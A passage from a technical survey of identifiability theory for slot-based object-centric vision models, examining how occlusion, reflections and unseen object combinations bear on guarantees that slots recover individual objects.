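$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_1}=m'(z_1)\big(a(z_1)-b(z_2)\big)+m(z_1)\,a'(z_1),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_2}=\big(1-m(z_1)\big)\,b'(z_2).$$

Where $0<m<1$, both are non-zero except by coincidence, for instance when the two objects have exactly the same brightness. The pixel responds to both slots, so the generator is not compositional. Differentiating once with respect to each variable gives

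$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_1\,\partial z_2}=-m'(z_1)\,b'(z_2),$$

so it is not additive either.

For example, let $m(z_1)=1/(1+e^{-z_1})$, with $z_1$ measured in pixel widths from the centre of the pixel. Object 1 has a constant brightness of 0.9, and $z_2$ is the brightness of object 2, initially 0.3. When the edge is at the centre of the pixel, $m=0.5$ and $m'=0.25$. The pixel's value is 0.6, and its responses to the two slots are $0.25\times0.6=0.15$ and 0.5. If object 2 brightens to 0.5, the response to object 1's position falls to 0.10. The pixel's response to object 1 therefore depends on object 2, which violates additivity.

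Higher orders do not help. Differentiating $p$ times with respect to $z_1$ and $q$ times with respect to $z_2$, with both at least 1, gives $-m^{(p)}(z_1)\,b^{(q)}(z_2)$. With the edge one pixel width further along, at $z_1=1$, the values are:

| Derivatives in $z_1$ | Derivatives in $z_2$ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.197 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.124 |

For the interaction to have order at most $n$, the product must be zero everywhere whenever $p+q=n+1$. Unless $m$ or $b$ is constant, this forces both to be polynomials, and the order is then the sum of their degrees (2 if both are linear). But $m$ can't be a non-constant polynomial if it is zero whenever object 1 is far from the pixel, because a polynomial that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere. A soft edge that never reaches zero doesn't change this, because only constant polynomials stay between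 0 and 1 at all positions. The interaction therefore has a finite order only if object 1's edge never leaves the pixel.

None of the three cases of interaction asymmetry covers ordinary occlusion. Brady and colleagues conceded in 2023 that their theory did not yet fully cover occlusion, because of the pixels at object borders. In 2024, Brady and colleagues described additive generators as limited to trivial interactions, such as those of objects that do not occlude one another. Their $n=2$ case extends beyond additive generators but does not cover moving edges.

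### Why sharp edges do not help

If $m$ jumps from 0 to 1, the pixel shows only one object in almost every scene, and the first problem nearly disappears. However, the proofs need derivatives. When a uniformly coloured object with a perfectly sharp edge moves slightly, usually no pixel changes, but occasionally one jumps. The Jacobian column for the object's position is therefore zero in almost every scene, so the generator is not a diffeomorphism. A real camera averages the light over the area of each pixel, which turns the jump into a ramp. Border pixels then mix both objects again, and the ramp has a corner at each end where the second derivative does not exist.

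Additivity fails for sharp edges too, as four scenes show:

| | Object 2 has brightness 0.3 | Object 2 has brightness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Object 1 is elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Object 1 covers the pixel | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In an additive image, moving object 1 onto the pixel would change the pixel's value by the same amount in both columns. Here the changes are 0.6 and 0.1, a discrepancy of 0.5. The largest error is smallest when this discrepancy is spread evenly over the four scenes, so any additive decoder must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. Lachapelle and colleagues make the same point in an appendix. If object B moves in front of object A, A's slot stays the same, so A's picture stays in the sum, and nothing in B's slot can make it disappear.

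Compositionality fails at far fewer pixels than additivity does. A 20-by-20-pixel box with a soft border one pixel wide has 76 border pixels and 324 interior ones, so at most 19% of its pixels violate compositionality in any one scene. Additivity fails at every pixel that the box can move onto and off, if what lies behind the box can vary. Sharpening the edge narrows the border but makes the cross-derivative larger in magnitude. Making the edge in the example ten times sharper would change the cross-derivative at its centre from −0.25 to −2.5. A generator can therefore be compositional at nearly every pixel of every scene and still be far from additive, although exact compositionality implies additivity for smooth generators.

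### What softmax masks can draw

The masked decoder of ordinary slot models can handle occlusion. Suppose that at some pixel a box has a score of 20, a ball behind it 10 and the wall 0. The softmax gives the box a weight of 0.99995. If the box moves away and its score there drops to −10, the ball gets 0.99995 instead. The scores act like a depth order. The decoder computes each score from one slot alone, so that slot must encode its own object's depth, but it needs no information about the other objects.

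The soft edge above is a masked decoder with two slots. A score of $z_1$ for the first slot and 0 for the second gives the weight $m(z_1)=1/(1+e^{-z_1})$. Masked decoders are not additive in general, because this one has a cross-derivative of −0.25. They are not exactly compositional either, because softmax weights never reach zero.

This leaves open whether a masked decoder excludes mixed codes in some other way. It does not always do so, even without occlusion. Suppose an image has two rows of pixels, each showing the edge of a white curtain against black. At horizontal position $x$, the upper row has brightness $\sigma(z_1-x)$ and the lower row $\sigma(z_2-x)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Every pixel responds to one curtain only, and the generator meets all the conditions of the 2023 theorem for compositional generators. Now let slot 1 store the sum $s=z_1+z_2$ and slot 2 the difference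 $d=z_1-z_2$. Let the decoder paint slot 1 white and slot 2 black, with these scores:

| | Score of slot 1 | Score of slot 2 | Weight of slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | $s/2-x$ | $-d/2$ | $\sigma(z_1-x)$ |
| Lower row | $s/2-x$ | $d/2$ | $\sigma(z_2-x)$ |

The reconstruction is perfect, and neither slot describes a single curtain. (Most slot decoders use the same network for every slot, but adding 100 to the sum would let that network tell the two slots apart.)

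The construction depends on the curtain's simple shape. With fixed colours, the two scores can reproduce a pixel from the sum and the difference only if the pixel's log-odds, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, change linearly with the object's position. A ball covers a given pixel only at middle heights, so the log-odds rise and then fall as it moves up, and the construction fails. Masks may therefore exclude mixed codes for more complex shapes. But perfect reconstruction through a masked decoder is not enough for a general guarantee, even on data that meet the strictest theorem's assumptions.

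### Shadows, mirrors and glass

Simple formulas for one pixel show how far other visual effects depart from the assumptions. In the table, $u$ is the position of the object that causes the effect, and $p$ and $v$ are the position and brightness of the object it acts on.

| Effect | Pixel value | Interaction order | Additive after taking logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny box that stays in place but varies in colour $c$, reflecting a moving ball | $c+r\,B(p)$ | 1 | Not needed |
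| Shadow moving across an object, or tinted glass sliding in front of it | $L(u)\,v$ | Not finite | Yes |
| Moving mirror | $r\,B(2u-p)$ | Not finite | Generally no |
| Moving glass that bends light | $B(p+\delta(u))$ | Not finite | Generally no |
| Occlusion by an object of brightness $a$ | $m(u)\,a+(1-m(u))\,v$ | Not finite | No |

**Shadows** that fall on an object with variable latents violate compositionality over their whole area, not just along a border, but they are still easier to handle than occlusion. A shadow that halves the light lowers a pixel of brightness 0.8 by 0.4 and one of brightness 0.2 by 0.1, so its effect is not additive. The natural logarithm of each brightness, however, falls by the same amount, 0.69. The theorem for additive decoders can therefore apply to the logarithms if its other conditions hold. This works only if the light multiplies the surface's brightness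 and no pixel is black. No such rescaling makes occlusion additive, because covering an object replaces its brightness.

**Mirrors** are harmless if they are fixed, because an object and its reflection then depend on the same latent variables and belong in the same slot. If the mirror can move, the reflection depends on the positions of both the mirror and the object. A flat mirror at position $u$ shows an object at position $p$ as if it were at $2u-p$, so moving the mirror by one centimetre shifts the reflection by two. The cross-derivatives then involve every derivative of the reflected object's brightness profile $B$, and they are all zero beyond some order only if $B$ is a polynomial.

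**Glass** combines several effects. Pure tint behaves like a shadow. Glare adds light, so a tinted pane with glare is neither a plain product nor a plain sum. Glass can also bend light, which shifts where the object behind it appears by an amount $\delta(u)$ that depends on where the glass is. Matthes and colleagues conclude that additivity allows semi-transparency only if the glass does not bend light and colours mix exactly additively.

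Reflections also create a conflict between reconstructing the image accurately and keeping each object's information in its own slot. In CLEVR6, a metal cube can reflect a nearby cylinder, and the reflection depends on the positions of both. A compositional decoder must draw each pixel of the reflection from one slot, so that slot needs information about both objects to draw the pixel correctly. The model can avoid mixing the two objects' information only by drawing the reflection wrongly or by letting two slots affect the same pixel.

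The models of Brady and colleagues illustrate the last two options. The spatial broadcast decoder left out the reflections. Its slots had ample capacity for a leak, but faint reflections probably contribute too little to the squared error for a leak to reduce it much. The regularised Transformer drew the reflections, and pictures of its Jacobian show both slots influencing those pixels, with most of the unnecessary interaction gone. These pictures cover a few scenes, and the experiment did not compare the slots with the true latent values, so it doesn't show whether the Transformer's slots were free of leaks.

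### Contact and physical interaction

Two objects that touch without overlapping in the image share only the pixels that straddle their common border. Contact affects the support more, because solid objects cannot be in the same place. This does little harm if two balls move in a plane. Matthes and colleagues note that one ball can still reach any free position while the other stays put, so the support remains connected in the ways a consistent matching requires. On a narrow rail, the balls cannot pass each other. If some videos start with the red ball on the left and others with the blue ball on the left, the support splits into two pieces, and a slot that represents the red ball in one piece may represent the blue ball in the other.

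Contact can also change an object's shape, as when a ball dents a cushion. If the depth of the dent is treated as one of the cushion's own latent variables, the cushion's pixels depend only on the cushion's slot. The two slots are then dependent, which the theorems allow as long as the depth can vary somewhat for a given position of the ball. If the ball's position determines the depth exactly, the support of the latent variables has no interior and the proofs fail. If the generator computes the dent instead, the cushion's pixels depend on both slots.

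Collisions over time are a separate matter. Suppose a video follows

$$x_t=f(z_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=g(z_t),$$

where $g$ describes the physics and $z_t$ also includes any velocities. The theorems about single images restrict $f$ and leave $g$ free. One billiard ball can send another across the table without either ball changing how the other looks at any given moment. Conversely, a shadow can darken a ball without moving it. Recovering the slots in every frame therefore does not imply that a model predicts collisions correctly. A single frame also doesn't reveal a ball's velocity, so a slot computed from one frame cannot contain everything needed for the prediction.

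### Theorems that allow shared pixels

Models of layered scenes are older than slot models. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) derives exact probabilities of image features for the dead leaves model, in which each pixel shows the foremost object. It argues that visual images arise from occlusion, not summation. The solution reproduces the statistics of natural images only if it accounts for relative depth at the boundaries between objects. This work starts from a known layering process, but a slot model has to learn an unknown generator.

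Matthes and colleagues prove recovery for some unknown generators whose objects share pixels. They count the non-zero entries of the Jacobian, that is, how many pairs of a latent variable and a pixel affect each other. Their condition is a *sparsity gap*: every description that mixes the slots must have more non-zero entries than the sparsest description that keeps them apart. In one of their examples, two objects with one latent variable each affect five pixels:

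$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\1&1\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The objects share the middle pixel, and the table has six non-zero entries. Subtracting the second column from the first cancels the shared entry but adds two others, so a code that mixes the slots this way has seven. With one latent variable per object, this gap between the two counts is guaranteed if each object shares less than half its pixels with the others. If the objects are also irreducible in a corresponding sense and the learned decoder has the same kind of gap, the slots are recoverable near each scene.

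Pairwise overlap can be misleading when there are more than two objects. In another example by Matthes and colleagues, each of three objects affects three pixels and shares one with each of the others. Every pair passes the test, since only one pixel in three is shared. But the shared entries have signs that make them cancel when all three columns are added, which leaves three non-zero entries, as many as each original column had. Replacing one column with this sum therefore mixes the objects without increasing the number of non-zero entries, so there is no gap.

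Occlusion can break the condition with only two objects. Suppose a small, uniformly coloured ball is in front of a large box whose brightness varies. Moving the ball slightly changes only the pixels along its edge, which all also depend on the box's brightness. Adding a multiple of the ball's column to the box's column then creates no new non-zero entries, so the sparsity gap disappears. The same scene violates an alternative condition of Matthes and colleagues, *mutual non-inclusion*, under which no latent variable's pixels may all lie within those of a latent variable from another slot. They say that this condition allows partial occlusion, and they give an object visible only through its reflection as an example of failure. By this reasoning, it also fails for a cup in front of a wall of variable brightness.

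Matthes and colleagues also discuss a large ball that can hide a small one. They argue that the slots are identifiable wherever the small ball is not behind the large one, citing a case where the balls share no pixels. The soft-edge calculation shows that this argument must also exclude scenes where the small ball is only partly covered. The argument then guarantees identifiability only for scenes without overlap, provided that the learned decoder keeps the slots apart in those scenes.

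### Tests with growing overlap

Counting non-zero entries is impractical as a training objective, so Matthes and colleagues use the compositional contrast instead. They prove that this substitution is justified for the five-pixel example if the scale of the code is fixed. The correct code then has a contrast of 1, while a rotated code that stores the sum and difference has a contrast of 2. The scale must be fixed because even the correct code has a positive contrast when objects share pixels, and a model could lower it just by rescaling its code.

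In one experiment, autoencoders were trained on artificial data with two, three or five slots. Each slot had three latent variables, and neighbouring slots shared an adjustable portion of the output values. With small overlaps, models that reached a low reconstruction error and a low normalised contrast generally recovered the slots. As the overlap grew, training was more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. However, the shared outputs were the same in every example, so the data did not include objects moving in front of one another.

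*Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025) uses more realistic scenes to test how well models complete partly hidden objects that have several parts. The slot models BO-QSA and DINOSAUR had trouble finding the borders between overlapping objects, while MaskCut and OC-Net failed to separate the objects. The paper's own model, ECO-Net, did much better. Completing a hidden shape requires knowledge of what such objects usually look like, which none of the identifiability theorems provides. The test also compares pictures of objects, so a slot that contains information about a neighbouring object could still score well.

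In video, earlier frames can show objects that are hidden in a later frame. *iSEE* (2026) uses the LA-CATER videos, where objects disappear and reappear, to check whether the slot that held an object before an occlusion still holds it afterwards. In one clip, a slot stopped representing its object while the object was still hidden. This is a failure for an agent that tracks objects by their slots, even if every visible object has a perfect slot in every frame.

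## Unseen combinations of objects

A model can recover every object in its training images and still fail on a new arrangement of the same objects. In the simplest two-ball data set of Lachapelle and colleagues, each ball can reach any height between 0 and 1, but the two are never both in the upper half. The training scenes therefore form an L when one height is plotted against the other. The theorem for additive decoders guarantees correct slots on the L, but not in the missing corner, where both balls are in the upper half.

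The Cartesian-product extension of the training scenes is the set of all combinations of slot values that occur somewhere in training:

$$\mathcal Z_{\text{CPE}}=\mathcal Z_1\times\mathcal Z_2\times\dots\times\mathcal Z_K.$$

Here $\mathcal Z_k$ contains every value that slot $k$ takes in at least one training scene. For the L, the extension is the whole square. Wiedemer and colleagues start from the square and call a subset of its scenes slot-supported if each slot takes all its possible values somewhere in the subset, as in the L. A model generalises compositionally if it recovers the slots on both the subset and the whole square.

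The extension contains new combinations of values seen in training, but no new values. If the right ball never rose above 0.5 in training, a scene with that ball at 0.8 is outside the extension, and none of the results below apply to it.

Training images alone cannot settle what happens in the missing corner. Let $b$ be a smooth function that is zero up to 0.5 and positive above it, let $P$ be a picture of a flash of light, and compare the true generator $f$ with

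$$\tilde f(z)=f(z)+b(z_1)\,b(z_2)\,P.$$

The two generators produce identical images on the L, but $\tilde f$ adds a flash whenever both balls are high. More training images from the L would not distinguish them. Any guarantee therefore rests on a restriction that cannot be tested with the training data.

### Drawing a new combination

Additivity is one such restriction. If the image is a sum of one picture per ball, three training scenes determine a scene in the missing corner:

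$$f(0.8,\,0.8)=f(0.8,\,0.2)+f(0.2,\,0.8)-f(0.2,\,0.2).$$

An additive decoder that has recovered the slots satisfies the same equation in its own code. Since it draws the three scenes on the right correctly, it must also draw the one on the left correctly. Corollary 3 of Lachapelle and colleagues states this for the whole Cartesian-product extension, under the same assumptions as their theorem on global recovery. That theorem matches the learned single-object pictures to the true ones for each value of each slot, so the values need not have occurred together.

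The resulting picture may still be impossible. Suppose two solid balls move in a plane and never overlap in training. The extension includes scenes with both balls in the same place, where the decoder adds their colours. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore also assume that every combination is a possible scene before they conclude that the new images are reasonable.

In the experiment, an additive decoder trained on the L could generate images with both balls in the upper half, while a non-additive decoder could not. On unseen scenes, the additive model had a Latent Matching Score of 89.5 out of 100, and the non-additive model 73.7. This difference is weak evidence of extrapolation because the score evaluates the encoder's codes, whereas the corollary is about the decoder. The gap was even larger on the training distribution, so the non-additive model did not get worse on new combinations.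 The generated images and the additive model's lower reconstruction error on unseen scenes test the corollary more directly.

Wiedemer and colleagues prove a similar result for compositional generators and additive decoders. They state it for any slot-supported subset, which is slightly too general, because their proof changes one slot while the others stay fixed. Suppose the two balls always have equal heights, and an "image" consists of two pixels whose values are those heights. Each ball still takes every value, so the diagonal is slot-supported. Now consider a decoder that computes

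$$0.75\,\hat z_1+0.25\,\hat z_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25\,\hat z_1+0.75\,\hat z_2.$$

If two balls always have equal heights in the training images, an additive decoder can reproduce every one of those images but still draw balls with heights of 0.2 and 0.8 at 0.35 and 0.65. Lachapelle and colleagues rule this out by requiring the training support to be regularly closed. Even a narrow strip around the diagonal of equal heights is enough, because it lets each ball move separately.

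Theorem 4.4 of Brady and colleagues (2024) extends the guarantee to generators with interaction order 2. It assumes that the decoder has already recovered the slots on a regularly closed training support. It also requires the true generator and the decoder to be diffeomorphisms with interaction of order at most $n$, for $n=0$, 1 or 2, in both seen and unseen scenes.

The proof relies on the fact that a short piece of a polynomial determines all of it. Take a pixel with the value $u(z_1)+w(z_2)+c\,z_1z_2$. Its response to the left ball is

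$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_1}=u'(z_1)+c\,z_2,$$

which is a straight line in $z_2$. When the left ball is at 0.8, the training scenes show the right ball only between 0 and 0.5. If the response is 0.30 with the right ball at 0.1 and 0.45 with it at 0.4, the line rises by 0.5 per unit of height, and the response at 0.8 must be 0.65. Brady and colleagues show that the decoder, once corrected for the relabelling inside the slots, has the same polynomial form. It agrees with the true generator on the short segment, so it agrees on the rest of the line.

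Extending a line also magnifies errors. If the two measured responses are wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the prediction at 0.8 is wrong by almost 0.04. The theorem assumes perfect recovery in training and does not bound such errors. Brady and colleagues only measured recovery on familiar combinations, so their experiments did not test the theorem. The theorem also does not apply when a new combination puts one object in front of another, because occlusion by a moving object has no finite interaction order.

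*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows more complex relations by breaking high-level concepts into simpler ones that can be recombined in similar contexts. The paper proves that this hierarchy of concepts can be recovered from data such as images paired with text. The slot models discussed here do not have the extra information that text provides.

### Reading a new combination

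A planner that uses slots starts from an image, so it needs a correct encoder as well as a correct decoder. The reconstruction loss trains the encoder only on familiar combinations. Given a picture of both balls at 0.8, the encoder might return 0.8 and 0.5, and a perfect decoder would then draw the wrong scene. Wiedemer and colleagues address this with the compositional consistency loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb E_{z'}\,\lVert \hat g(\hat f(z'))-z'\rVert^2,$$

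where $z'$ is a code that combines slots from different training images. One training step works as follows:

1. Encode two training images, for example with heights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).
2. Fill each slot of a new code with the corresponding slot of one of the two images, chosen at random. One possible result is (0.8, 0.8).
3. Decode the new code into a picture. No training image shows this scene.
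4. Encode the picture and compare the result with the code from step 2. If the encoder returns (0.8, 0.5), the loss is $0.3^2=0.09$.

The encoder may return the slots in a different order, so Wiedemer and colleagues match them with the Hungarian algorithm before comparing them. The method depends on the decoder drawing scenes correctly, because an encoder trained on incorrectly drawn scenes would learn to encode real ones incorrectly. Random mixing also makes less sense for complex images, where it can produce a code with two backgrounds.

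Their Theorem 3 guarantees recovery on every combination under these conditions:

- The true generator is a twice-differentiable diffeomorphism that is compositional and irreducible for all combinations.
- The training scenes form a convex, slot-supported subset.
- The decoder is additive everywhere and compositional on the training codes.
- The reconstruction loss and the consistency loss are both exactly zero.

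The proof first uses a version of the theorem for compositional generators to show that the slots are correct on the training scenes. Because the decoder is additive, it then also renders every new combination correctly, and zero consistency loss means that the encoder inverts the decoder on those images.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The L is not convex, since the midpoint between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) is (0.6, 0.6), which lies in the missing corner. Theorem 3 as stated therefore does not cover this standard example. But the steps of the proof that use convexity need only path-connectedness and aligned-connectedness, and the L has both properties.

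The first condition is harder to relax. As the section on additive decoders showed, a generator that is compositional for every combination can draw two balls in separate columns, but not objects that move around the same area.

### An experiment with two sprites

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the method on images of two coloured shapes against a black background. Each shape was a triangle or a square, with its own horizontal and vertical position, size and hue. In the 100,000 training images, the two shapes were similar in every property, apart from a horizontal shift that kept them from overlapping. The test images for new combinations paired less similar shapes. The researchers discarded images in which the shapes were too close, so neither set contained occlusion. The shapes could still cover the same pixels in different images, so the experiment goes beyond Theorem 3.

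To test the decoder alone, they took an image of a new combination and found two familiar images that each contained one of its shapes with the same properties. They encoded both images, combined the slots for those two shapes and decoded the result. An additive decoder drew the new scene well, but the full autoencoder reconstructed it poorly until training included the consistency loss.

They then changed Slot Attention one step at a time. They replaced the masked decoder with an additive one, which computes each mask with a separate sigmoid instead of a softmax across slots. In the last step, they replaced the random starting slots with fixed ones, which makes the encoder deterministic. The table gives $R^2$ on new combinations, with the spread across runs.

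| Version of Slot Attention | Recovery of true slots | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.71 ± 0.02 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.02 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss, fixed start | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |

All four versions scored 0.99 on both measures for familiar combinations. Additivity alone made almost no difference, as expected if the encoder was still encoding the new images incorrectly. The consistency loss accounted for most of the improvement in slot recovery, and the fixed start for most of the improvement in reconstruction. A random start makes the consistency loss harder to satisfy, because the same image can give different codes. The experiment did not include a masked decoder trained with the consistency loss, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends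 on additivity.

The score of 0.99 on familiar combinations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two shapes were so similar in training that one shape's size predicts the other's with an $R^2$ of about 0.87. A slot that held the wrong shape would therefore also have scored well. New combinations are a stricter test because the shapes differ more. Wiedemer and colleagues also reported only runs that, judged by eye, had separated the shapes in familiar images, so the table's scores apply only when training has already succeeded on those images.

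### Why an encoder is harder to restrict

The consistency loss needs a decoder, but many of the most successful vision models are encoders without one. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* examines whether restricting the encoder itself could make it represent new combinations of objects correctly. The paper calls a method generative if it obtains the code by inverting a learned decoder, and non-generative if an encoder computes it directly.

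For an additive generator, the restriction on the decoder is simple. All second derivatives that pair latent variables from different slots must be zero, in familiar and unfamiliar scenes alike. To find the corresponding restriction on the true inverse $g$, differentiate $g(f(z))=z$ with respect to two latent variables $z_i$ and $z_j$ from different slots. The terms with mixed derivatives of $f$ disappear because $f$ is additive. For each output $g_s$ this leaves

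$$\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\Big)^{\!\top} H_s\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}=0,$$

where $H_s$ is the table of second derivatives of $g_s$ with respect to the pixels.

The vector $\partial f/\partial z_i$ is the change in the image when $z_i$ changes slightly, for example a bright upper edge and a dark lower edge when a ball rises. The equation restricts $H_s$ only along such changes, which differ from scene to scene. Geometrically, they are tangent to the surface formed by all possible images at that image. Enforcing the equation on an unseen scene requires knowing how its image changes when an object moves, which is the information a decoder supplies.

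Theorem 3.2 shows that, without knowledge of the generator, a penalty on the encoder's first and second derivatives at one image has almost nothing to rule out. Let $d$ be the number of latent variables, and suppose images have at least $d^3$ values. Then for any image, any second derivatives of the encoder at that image, and almost any first derivatives, some additive generator has an inverse with exactly those derivatives. Two objects with five latent variables each need only 1,000 image values, far fewer than even a small colour image has.

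A further result concerns restrictions built into the encoder's architecture. Suppose that images have as many values as there are latent variables, and that a class of encoders contains the inverse of every additive generator. If the sum of any two encoders in the class also belongs to it, the class can approximate every continuous function. For example, two additive generators have the inverses

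$$(x_1-x_2^3,\;x_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(-x_1-x_2^3,\;-x_2).$$

Their sum is $(-2x_2^3,\,0)$, and similar sums produce all polynomials. Such a class is too large to favour correct codes. This argument does not apply to networks of a fixed size, because they are not closed under addition.

The paper acknowledges that neither result proves that encoders must fail on new combinations, since training might still produce a good one. Compositional generators are also easier to handle because they have an inverse in which each pixel influences only one slot, although one still needs to know which pixels belong to which slot.

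### Search, replay and pretraining

The experiments in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* use PUG, a dataset of photorealistic computer-generated scenes, each with two animals from 32 categories and one of ten backgrounds. Three versions of the data withhold different combinations from training. A linear classifier, trained on familiar combinations, predicts both animals and the background from the slots, and an answer counts as correct only if all three are right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new combinations for encoders trained from scratch.

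| New combination | Slot Attention, trained on labels | Transformer, trained on labels | Transformer, trained by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.002 | 0.008 | 7.9 |
| Animal and texture | 53.2 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Two animals | 98.0 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

On familiar combinations, every model scored at least 99.8%. The models may still have recognised some objects despite the near-zero scores in the first row, because a model that always identified the animals but guessed the background from them would also score zero. The animals never hide one another, so the last row comes closest to a compositional generator, for which the theory predicts an easier task. Ordinary encoders generalised without help in that row.

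The paper then inverts the decoder on new combinations in two ways. Generative replay uses the consistency loss to train the encoder on recombined slots while the decoder stays fixed. Gradient-based search works on one image at a time. It starts from the encoder's code and adjusts it step by step to reduce

$$\lVert x-\hat f(\hat z)\rVert^2.$$

Replay raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4%, and adding search improved it further. The gains from search do not come from the decoder alone, because search also favoured codes for which the classifier gave confident answers.

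The theorems explain only part of the improvement. An animal in front of a background occludes it, and the assumed class of generators does not include occlusion. The decoder was also a Transformer that only approximates the required form. Replay still reached 78.5% when the decoder had no attention penalty and different parts of the image could exchange information, so limiting the interaction between slots added about five points. Having slots at all seems to matter more, since a convolutional decoder that worked from a single undivided code gained much less from search.

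An animal and its texture belong to the same slot, so an animal with a new texture, such as a blue elephant, is a new value of one slot and lies outside the Cartesian-product extension. None of the theorems above covers this case, and replay cannot create it by exchanging slots. Search still improved the results on this data set.

Large-scale pretraining is the main alternative to a decoder. The paper cites Balestriero and LeCun (2024), *How Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception*, as an example of the view that generative methods are unnecessary. The experiments partly support this view. Encoders pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, such as DINOv1 and I-JEPA, did better on new backgrounds than encoders trained from scratch. DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which learned from much larger collections, did better still, without replay or search. The trend for textures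 was similar but weaker.

This result shows that, with enough data, a decoder is not the only practical route to new combinations. It does not show that the pretrained encoders extrapolate in the sense of the theorems, because their pretraining photographs may already have included similar combinations. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of scale, because the encoders differed in architecture and training method as well as in the amount of data.

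The generative approach needs less data but more computation. One training step on 32 images took about 55 milliseconds for an encoder trained on labels and 366 milliseconds with a decoder. Replay adds 15,000 steps of about 170 milliseconds each, or about 43 minutes in total, after which the encoder runs at its usual speed. Search must restart for every new batch. At 750 steps of 215 milliseconds each, it takes more than two and a half minutes for 32 images, which is far too slow for a robot that has to react to what it sees.

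## What a guarantee allows one to say about a trained model's slots

Five premises must be true for the theorems about decoders to support a conclusion about a trained slot model such as "slot 3 is the ball."

| Premise | What one can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The true generator meets the theorem's assumptions | Whether the images visibly violate them, for example through occlusion | Which variables really generated the images |
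| The decoder belongs to the theorem's class and has the right number of latent dimensions | The architecture, and the decoder's derivatives at sampled codes | The number of dimensions behind the data |
| The loss is exactly at its minimum | The loss on any set of images | How much mixing the remaining loss allows |
| The training data are unlimited | The loss on new images from the same source | Scenes too rare to appear in either set |
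| The slots have the same order in every image | The order in scenes with known objects | The order in all other scenes |

A model can fit the data perfectly even if the premise that the true generator is compositional is false. Suppose one motor shifts a pair of curtains in the same direction and another moves them apart. The true latent variables are the positions of the motors, and each affects the pixels of both curtains. A model with a compositional decoder can still reconstruct every image by giving each curtain its own slot. Its success shows that *some* compositional generator could have produced the images, even though the real process used other variables.

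Even if all five premises hold, the theorem only guarantees that some slot represents the ball. Comparing two images that differ only in the ball's position is enough to identify that slot, because no other slot can change between them.

### Why a small loss is not enough

None of the theorems for slot decoders bounds how much the slots can mix objects when the loss is slightly above its minimum, and a small example shows that the mixing can be complete.

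Let two lamps light separate areas, and let lamp $k$ at brightness $b_k$ produce the picture $b_kP_k+\eta\,b_k^2Q_k$, where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are different patterns and $\eta$ is a small number. For any $\eta$ except zero, this generator is sufficiently nonlinear, so an additive decoder with zero loss must recover the lamps. Now store the sum $s$ and the difference $d$ of the brightnesses instead. Since

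$$b_1^2=\frac{s^2+d^2}{4}+\frac{sd}{2},\qquad b_2^2=\frac{s^2+d^2}{4}-\frac{sd}{2},$$

an additive decoder can draw everything except $\eta\,\frac{sd}{2}(Q_1-Q_2)$. If $\eta=0.01$ and all brightnesses and patterns lie between 0 and 1, no pixel is wrong by more than 0.005. Yet neither slot describes a single lamp. Making $\eta$ smaller reduces the loss further without reducing the mixing at all.

A model can also miss a small object with little effect on its average loss. If a ball covers 12 of an image's 4,096 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5, leaving it out raises the mean squared error by only about 0.0007.

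### Results that tolerate small violations

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, ask which identifiability theorems still hold approximately when their assumptions are slightly wrong. The theorem of Kivva and colleagues is among those that do not, because the piecewise affine generators it assumes can closely approximate generators that lead to wrong codes.

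Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate the problem with two Gaussian latent variables. Their generator is a piecewise linear approximation of a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre, so the data look almost the same as the latent variables. In theory, the data determine this generator up to a linear map. But when they started a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, training moved it to a plain rotation of the data. The learning signal was too weak to outweigh the network's bias toward simple functions.

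They also prove a positive result for generators that nearly preserve small distances. (With more pixels than latent variables, such a generator can still be curved, like a rolled-up sheet of paper.) Let $\Theta$ measure how far the true generator is from preserving distances. For independent, non-Gaussian latent variables and small enough $\Theta$, the mean correlation between true and inferred variables is at least

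$$1-C\,\Theta^2.$$

Halving the deviation divides the largest possible shortfall by four. However, the bound applies to only one of the models that fit the data, roughly the one that best preserves distances. Finding that model is a hard optimisation problem. The value of $\Theta$ depends on the unknown generator, and the analysis assumes unlimited data.

This theorem is about single independent variables, so it does not cover slots with dependent contents. Ordinary objects can also violate its main assumption. For example, if a ball's size varies, moving it one pixel changes the image more when the ball is large.

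Nelson and colleagues bound the disagreement between training runs. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, two optimal runs agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. Even a distortion of 1% ($L = 0.01$) makes this square root about 0.14. The bound still assumes that both runs reached the minimum.

*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) is closer to the slot setting because it concerns groups of latent variables. It proves that these groups are recovered exactly while the error in the assumed structure is below a threshold, and bounds the recovery error otherwise. But a user of a slot model does not know how far the assumed structure is from the true one. None of these results uses a slot model's measured reconstruction loss to bound how much its slots mix objects.

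### What tests can refute

Without such a bound, the evidence has to come from tests on the trained model.

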